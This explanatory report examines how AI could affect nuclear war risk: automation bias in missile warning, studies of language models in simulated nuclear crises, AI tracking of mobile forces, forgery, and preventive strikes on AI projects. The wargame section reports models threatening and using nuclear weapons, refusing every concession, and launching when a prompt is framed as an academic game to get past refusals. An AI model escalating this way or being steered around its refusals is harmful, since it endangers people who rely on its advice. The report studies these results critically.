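In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the researchers cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also volunteers, who spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The study is encouraging about young officers in calm conditions, but much less informative about a warning crew on duty at night.

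More accurate machines may make people worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They also observe that AI errors tend to be plausible but false, which makes them more like the 1979 false alarm, which looked like a coherent attack, than the 1980 one, which displayed random 2s.

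In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, but made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The best policy for fact-checking was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and give the uncertain ones to people. That policy would be dangerous for missile warning, because Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the highest confidence level.

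### Why a shared error is worse than a bad sensor

Dual phenomenology protects against false alarms only if the two kinds of sensor fail for separate reasons. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that an alarm is real equals the probability of a real alarm divided by the probability of any alarm, real or false. Sensors that fail for the same reason make false alarms more likely, which lowers that chance.

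All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that each time the officers check, there is a 1 in 1 million chance that an attack is under way. Each sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. A billion checks would then include 1,000 real attacks.

| What raises the alarm | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance the alarm is real |
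|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 10 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that share an AI step | 980 | 10,010 | about 9% |

In the last row, a single AI program processes the data from both sensors, and 1 time in 100,000 it wrongly reports an attack on both channels. This produces 10,000 false double alarms, compared with ten from the independent sensors. An engineer comparing components might still consider the program the most reliable part of the system, because its error rate is a tenth of each sensor's. An officer who treats the two alarms as independent confirmations would think an attack was 99% likely, when the actual probability is 9%.

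Improving the sensors would not help her. Even if neither ever gave a false alarm of its own, the figure would still be 9%, because nearly all the false double alarms come from the shared program. Two independent sensors would give about 50% even if each were ten times worse, with a false alarm every 1,000 checks. To get back to 98%, the shared program could err only once in 100 million checks. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million checks without an error, or 570 years at one check a minute.

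A third sensor of the same quality would help if its data bypassed the AI. If it detected nothing, the chance of a real attack would fall from 9% to about 1 in 1,000. The officers in 1979 had that kind of evidence.

The starting probability also matters, as Wright's point about the calm of 1979 suggests. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack at each check to 1 in 1,000, the same double alarm from the shared AI program would be 99% likely to be real. An officer who reasoned perfectly would believe the alarm, and if it was false, she would be wrong without having shown any automation bias.

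### People err too

People helped cause some of these alarms, including the one set off by a simulated attack in November 1979. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of that November and the following June were preventable. The military then spent $16 million on a separate test site. NORAD added programs to check outgoing messages against the data behind them and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a second angle, so sunlight could not fool both views at once. None of these fixes needed AI. A rule that blocked any missile count the sensors did not support would probably have stopped the June alarms before SAC saw them, and it would have been more dependable than training every duty officer to recognize a false alarm as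 Petrov did.

But engineers can only prevent failures they have thought of. The fix that NORAD installed after 3 June did not work on 6 June, and GAO wrote that no system can cover every exception. Forden points out that the United States had a new and unexpected alarm only seven months after the first. Users of a well-tested system also see fewer errors they could learn from, and the 2016 review found that people are most likely to defer to a system in that situation.

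A fallible officer can still add a lot of safety if her errors have different causes from the machine's. Suppose she looks at the raw data and catches 90% of the false double alarms in the last row of the table, while forwarding every real one. The chance that an alarm she forwards is real then rises from 9% to about 50%, or to about 91% if she catches 99%. If she sees only the AI's summary, she cannot catch any of the false alarms, and the chance stays at 9%.

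### What makes review work

Officers need enough time to check a second source. In 1979 they had doubts after one minute but took about six to reach a verdict, roughly twice as long as Bruce Blair's estimate allows for a first assessment. If a missile is fired from a submarine close to the coast, there may be no time for review unless the government is prepared to wait for the first explosion.

Procedures also have to make people check the second source. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer was supposed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards SAC told him to first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the command centres also kept a secure telephone line permanently open to override false computer warnings faster. An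 AI that merges every feed into one picture would eliminate the check against sensor data if the military removed the separate displays to save space or staff. It would make the telephone line less useful if the person at the other end saw the same merged picture and, as Podvig worries, did not know how the software had produced it.

The cadet study is some evidence that training helps, and Petrov's knowledge of his software is an example of what to teach. Drills should probably include plausible but false warnings that the machine reports with high confidence, because crews who practise only with correct warnings learn to trust the warnings they get.

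Officers also have to be free to act on their doubts. Petrov broke his instructions and was later reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the alarm on as real. Podvig suggests that a checklist option to say they did not trust the display might have helped the Americans in 1980.

An officer who is free to reject a false alarm may also reject a real one. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would teach crews to ignore a genuine attack, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have coped with a genuine attack that began with a burst of erroneous data. Missing a warning does less harm to a country whose submarines can retaliate days later, so it can tolerate officers who hesitate. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first half hour will be tempted to punish officers for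 hesitating.

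## What do language models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models playing national leaders have often threatened nuclear attacks and sometimes carried them out, but how often depends heavily on the game. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in every game with a deadline, but in another it almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. The results are therefore poor evidence of what AI would do in a real crisis, but better evidence that the advice a government received would depend on which model it picked and how its staff worded the question.

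### Payne's crisis games

The best-known games are those Payne ran at King's College London for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led opposing states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two invented states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Both sides act at the same time each turn. A model first assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's next move, and announces what it intends to do. It then chooses an action, which may differ from the one it announced.

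The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they stood before the crisis. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to destroying the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave the actions scores that the models could not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 850 for a threat against cities.

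The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its 14 games (a game against itself counts twice).

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

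King's College London's *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and many headlines repeated the figure. It is easy to misread because the category covers everything scored 450 or more, including threats to destroy cities, so a game could count without any nuclear explosion. A game also counts if either side reached that level even once. Excluding the last turn of each game, the models acted at that level in 28 of about 616 choices, or roughly 5%.

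Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike. The other two cases were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. To imitate miscommunication and technical failure, Payne's rules give each nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of being raised one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. A LessWrong post with the mocking title *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The accidents may also have inflated the other figures, because the rival sees only the escalated move and some of the later escalation may have been a response to moves that no model chose.

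No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Payne concludes that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal. Returning forces to their starting positions is arguably a withdrawal, but it does not offer the rival anything.

Payne suggests that training may leave models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is another possible explanation. Each turn, the side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models did not see the numbers, but they could see territory change hands. In 1962 Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles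 from Turkey. Payne's game is zero-sum, so it could not have rewarded either side for a trade that left both better off.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Claude escalated about as much either way, but it won all six of its games against other models without a deadline and only two of six with one.

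Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2's safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He has no access to OpenAI's training records and says he cannot prove this.

Some deadline games also had more extreme briefings than the open-ended games. One told the model that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Another warned that defeat could mean execution for the country's leaders and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. The race for mineral deposits is a cleaner test because its briefing did not mention nuclear weapons or threaten the state's survival. It said only that whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win all the deposits. GPT-5.2 still reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games. In one, it was behind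 on the final turn, ordered a limited nuclear strike because it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, released the benchmark in August 2026 and later revised it. Two international relations specialists wrote its 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state decides how far to escalate a crisis. The others cover three topics, with 25 scenarios each: joining arms control agreements, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

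The team put different real countries in the same scenarios and added sentences to some of them, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. There are no correct answers, so the scores show only how often a model picks each option, with every scenario counting equally. These are the results for the escalation scenarios:

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
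|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 42% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 36% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 29% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 45% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 48% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

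The models chose from five options, so a model answering at random would recommend nuclear use 20% of the time and a nuclear threat another 20%. All eight models recommended nuclear use far less often than that, but GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats about as often as chance would predict.

A model that is cautious on one subject may not be cautious on another. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, and it rejected arms control cooperation 69% of the time. Claude never recommended nuclear use but rejected cooperation slightly more than half the time. ERNIE and GPT-5.2 chose cooperation most often, at 59% and 56%. Every model advised against a state building its own nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, rounded to the nearest percent.

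On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because a good adviser would account for differences in states' nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that some advisers favoured a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and the other five models showed no significant change.

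When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two planners who asked the same model the same question could therefore get different advice, one to threaten nuclear war and the other to wait.

### The games of 2024

Two earlier studies gave reason to expect that language models would escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

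Later studies also found the models unpredictable, but differed on how aggressive they are. The models Payne tested escalated readily, while those Jensen and colleagues tested seldom recommended nuclear use. After reading Rivera's and Payne's results, League and Dawson expected escalation in their own game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). But in the first version, AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations.

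### How much the set-up decides

GPT-5.2's results in three of these studies show how much the set-up matters. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only the last move. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test, compared with under 0.01% of its answers in the benchmark.

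Touchent deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt and told the model that its leaders expected to win. The prompt also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The launch rate near 100% mostly shows that a model will launch in a game when it is told that victory is expected and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

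The more useful result is that small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often a model launched. When its state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to write it in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Touchent ran each version only 30 times, but these gaps are too large to be chance. A defence ministry could test and approve a model, then change its behaviour by adding an instruction about language that seemed unrelated to nuclear weapons.

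Role-play complicates Payne's results too. He nicknames Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its unpredictable reputation as a tool. But Beta's briefing had already described its leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so Gemini may just have been playing the part. Payne replies that the models played both states and kept their own styles. His alliance scenario supports him, because it shows that the choice of model matters, even if the script does too. With the same briefing, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities.

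Computers may also have made nuclear use more likely in wargames before language models arrived. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

### No human players, and nobody dies

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence writer Peter W. Singer says a New York Post headline was accurate in calling AI models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". But Payne's games had no human players, so they can't support that comparison. The benchmark has no human answers either. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need a wide range of people.

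People also use nuclear weapons in wargames. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that "some people just like to pretend to use nukes". He added that organisers who want to study how to restore peace after a nuclear strike have to make sure one happens. To find out whether models are more aggressive than people, researchers would need people to play the same game under the same rules.

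Even a game with human players would not reproduce a real crisis, because the players would know that nobody was going to die. In Payne's rules, no victory condition depends on how many people are killed. Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that the human taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks and has never faced enough pressure to break.

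*The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) takes up a more basic objection from the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, that wargames are useful because they expose how people think under pressure, which a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis does not do. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what presidents would do. It is a weaker objection to using such games to test software that might one day advise a president, because the tester wants to know how the software behaves.

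The models are also old. Payne used a version of Claude from May 2025, and a ChinaTalk reader pointed out that his Claude and Gemini models were among the cheaper ones available. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer or larger models may be more restrained, but the evidence is mixed. In Touchent's English tests, Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than Sonnet, never launched when its state was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when its state was losing.

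### Would a leader listen?

Singer's main objection to the games is that no political leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life or follow its advice against their own judgment, just as they would not let it choose a Supreme Court justice. Autocrats are even less inclined to share power, and Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Secret projects would not appear among those requests, but his argument about the launch decision is convincing.

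Payne agrees with much of it. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he replies that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation.

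Presidents choose from options that others have prepared, so advice can influence them without contradicting them. Vaddi imagines AI recommending options in a nuclear war, and thinks it might give officials a decent starting point for writing crisis plans. If the model's draft included a nuclear threat but no compromise, and nobody on the staff added one, the president could reject the threat without ever considering a compromise.

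The benchmark's answer choices sometimes left out the response a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on conditions, while the original choices had been only to cooperate or refuse. People wrote those choices, so this kind of omission is not unique to AI, but a model that drafted options for many offices could repeat the same omission in all of them.

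None of these studies measured how much a model's advice changes people's decisions. Staff could accept a bad draft because of automation bias or reject a good one because they distrust AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving many teams of experienced officials the same crisis, having half the teams start from a model's draft, and comparing the options each team sends to its president.

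## Can AI make nuclear war likelier without a part in the launch decision?

AI could make nuclear war likelier even if every government kept it out of launch decisions. A state might strike first because it believed AI had revealed where its submarines were, because fast conventional attacks were destroying its radars, because forged evidence had misled its leaders, or because a rival seemed close to building an AI that would leave it defenceless. In most of these cases, fear alone could start the war, even if the AI worked less well than people thought.

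### Finding the weapons that are meant to survive

A state with second-strike capability usually keeps some of its missiles on submarines or trucks, where an enemy will struggle to find them. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project tried to use AI to target the Soviet Union's mobile missile launchers, according to Geist and Lohn (2018). Their study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that the research organisation RAND held with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. It describes how the risk would grow with modern AI. Software becomes good at combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals to follow the launchers, and the state that owns them then fears losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, that state may fire before it can be disarmed, and its rival may attack while it still knows where the launchers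 are.

A mobile launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight, even if the attacker knew where it was at launch. In RAND's model, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover everywhere the launcher could go during a ten-minute missile flight. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, the attacker would need only one or two warheads, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough. AI tracking would therefore be most threatening when the attacker also had weapons close to the launchers, and Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree not to base such weapons there.

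*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's choice into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the whole enemy arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking is better than waiting only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 910 to make a first strike worthwhile. At 50% the threshold drops to 102, and at 90% to about 12. Better tracking would therefore make a first strike much more tempting long before success was certain.

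The formula also assumes that waiting does no harm, which may not be true in a crisis. If a leader thinks the enemy may strike first and puts the expected loss from waiting at 40, the threshold at a 50% chance of success falls from 102 to 22. Each side's fear of a first strike can then give the other side a reason to strike first.

Sceptics reply that no attacker could get π high enough, or know that it had. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that nobody could rehearse it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, described the physical limits on finding submarines in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for low-frequency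 sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of faint wakes, but the defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of sinking all ten. To have a 99% chance of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each one. But the chances might not be independent, because a new method that revealed one submarine could reveal the others. Winter-Levy noted that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters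 to reach the open ocean.

Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks high costs have protected deterrence more than physics has, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for whichever country leads in AI. That country could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Its rival could build more missiles, but each might cost more to build than to defeat.

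Pimpale's figures don't fully support the $100,000 interceptor he imagines. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold saving would only make the two equal, and a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads make up between 49% and 69% of spending, so eliminating them entirely would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. He argues that components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, which AI could also automate.

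His stronger point is that decoys and new submarines take years to build, and a country far behind in AI might not have that long. Lalwani also said that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation.

Countermeasures can create dangers of their own. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, yet Russia is developing this missile partly as a hedge against future American defences. Its long flight time might let Russia launch it early in a crisis to keep it safe, and the United States could mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

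A planned disarming strike therefore remains unlikely for now, but that doesn't refute the RAND argument. Geist and Lohn wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising. Fearon considers mutual fear in a crisis more likely to lead to war than a deliberate attempt at disarmament.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

Some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack on the United States as well as conventional missiles fired at troops abroad. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy fighting a conventional war would have good reason to attack such systems, and their owner might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

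AI makes attacks on missile forces more dangerous by speeding up the war. American forces already use the Maven software to find and strike targets faster. If a country lost a third of its missile brigades over six months, its leaders could study the pattern and ask the enemy what it was doing. If the country lost the same number in an afternoon, its leaders might conclude the rest would be gone by evening. The attacker might not know that a brigade it had hit carried nuclear warheads.

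Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes an extreme version that he calls a flash war (in Kreps and colleagues). Automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before leaders understand what is happening. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Nobody can undo a missile strike, though, whereas stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades.

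The best recent evidence is mixed. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck airfields housing long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack can damage nuclear forces without causing nuclear war. But the drones hit only part of Russia's arsenal, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia might have responded differently if the United States had attacked its bombers, radars and mobile missiles at the same time.

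*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* proposes that states pledge never to strike military nuclear facilities. Targeting software could help by checking every proposed target against a list of these facilities. That would work for known sites, but states hide their mobile launchers, and few would tell an enemy where they are.

### Hidden intrusion and forged evidence

Cyberattacks can cause a war by giving the two sides different ideas of who would win. Suppose one country has secretly disabled its rival's air defences. It becomes more willing to fight, but can't reveal its advantage without giving the rival a chance to repair the damage. The rival thinks its defences still work, so it refuses to back down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two states could go to war this way, both expecting to win. AI would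 increase this danger if it made such attacks easier to carry out and harder to detect.

Nuclear forces are harder to disable than most targets. The Institute for Law & AI points out that their missiles can run on 1950s technology. Fearon recommends separating command systems more strictly from outside networks and protecting messages with printed tables of random codes. He adds that cutting communications would disarm a state only temporarily, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If both sides suspected intrusions, they might trust their own equipment less and be more reluctant to start a war, which he calls "a mild force for peace".

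A government that doubted that its communications would survive an attack might authorize more officers to launch nuclear weapons without orders. Pimpale thinks that hackers are unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system, but that AI could help them confuse it, delay it, or make its operators trust it less.

Forged evidence would influence leaders directly. Someone might release a fake recording of a president ordering an attack, along with false satellite images and hundreds of invented witnesses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls AI that creates such elaborate deceptions a "fog of war machine." A terrorist group or a third country might have as much reason as either rival to create them.

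A fake video doesn't produce a missile track on radar, but it could change how officers interpret a track that appears by mistake. In the earlier invented example, two sensors share an AI step. If forgeries convinced officers that the chance of attack before any alarm was 1 in 1,000 when it was still 1 in 1 million, a double alarm would make them 99% sure of an attack when the alarm was 91% likely to be false.

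Forgery would also make honest reassurance less believable, since a real video of a leader promising restraint could look like another fake. Direct, authenticated contact between governments would help, but only if they had set it up beforehand. Forgery is probably the least documented of the four dangers. The argument that it could make war likelier relies mainly on imagined crises, and it is hard to know how quickly intelligence agencies would expose a fake.

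### Attacking before a rival gains decisive AI

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong, even if the rival is not about to attack. Leaders would have to believe that the rival's AI would give it lasting dominance, that little time remained, that an attack would stop the project, and that stopping it was worth the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors find precedents in the early nuclear age, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, even though it faced the prospect of a hostile state with atomic bombs.

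*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, is less stable than a nuclear standoff. A nuclear state can wait safely because it could retaliate if attacked, but on this argument, a state that lost the AI race could not retaliate against a winner that dominated it in every field.

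Fearon rejects that assumption, because the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. If nuclear retaliation remains possible, losing the AI race would be damaging but survivable, and states would have less reason to start a war over it. Much of the case for preventive attack depends on whether AI can destroy second-strike capability, or at least whether leaders believe it can.

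Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That is less reassuring given President Trump's declaration, which they quote, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

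Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote his proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They want to turn the threat of attack into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail. If that didn't work, they could openly hack data centres or their power supplies, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

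"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotaging a rival's AI project is easier than defending one. A data centre buried deep underground might take three to five times as long to build, and insiders or hackers could still reach it. The paper argues that if every government understood this, none would dare to race, which would also reduce the risk of a rushed project leading to loss of control. It calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and says it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, but that keeping it stable requires some care. It recommends that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, place data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

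In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that states rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI project. Even if they could, a government would have to decide when to attack, and Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves list defining such thresholds among the hard problems of deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, but MAIM would require a government to judge from incomplete evidence whether a program in a foreign data centre was about to become too dangerous. MAIM would therefore be exposed to false alarms, much as launch on warning is.

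Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to hide sabotage. But a developer who blamed a failed run on an ordinary bug would not be deterred from trying again. Open sabotage would be a clearer warning, but it would also put more pressure on a nuclear-armed government to retaliate.

The most useful part of MAIM may be its advice on limiting escalation, which would help even governments that rejected the rest of the plan. If states are going to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, they would be safer knowing in advance how the other side will interpret the sabotage.

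Other proposals try to make an attack less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient to attack. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which relies on data centres staying vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building such assurances into AI hardware, including a guarantee that a state's AI work won't undermine anyone else's nuclear deterrent.

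### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Geist and Lohn also describe how AI could help. More reliable warning would reduce the chance that a false alarm leads to retaliation. Better intelligence would make a surprise attack harder to prepare in secret, and might let the United States reassure its allies with a smaller arsenal. But they attach demanding conditions: rivals would need similar capabilities and peaceful intentions, and officials' trust in the systems would have to be justified. If only one side had better warning and intelligence, the other would feel more exposed than before.

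AI could also check whether states are keeping their agreements. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine software that would examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the code complied. A human inspector might notice or leak other secrets. Governments could use similar software to check satellite images against a treaty's limit on missile launchers.

The drawback is that software good at counting launchers may also be good at targeting them. A treaty inspector needs only an occasional accurate total, while an attacker needs every launcher's current position. An agreement could therefore allow periodic counts but not continuous tracking, though a state with the satellites and the software might be able to do both.

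AI could improve communication in a crisis without threatening any country's missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a hotline only afterwards. AI could translate messages immediately, check whether they were genuine, and flag wording that the other side might misread. But Brundage warns that hotlines may still be too slow for a war between automated systems unless governments prepare for such a war.

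The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI progress could be stabilising if it is also more transparent (Kreps and colleagues). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals' AI can do. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on transparency, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain about their rivals' AI and give them less time to find out what it can do.

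### Why the two risks can't simply be ranked or added

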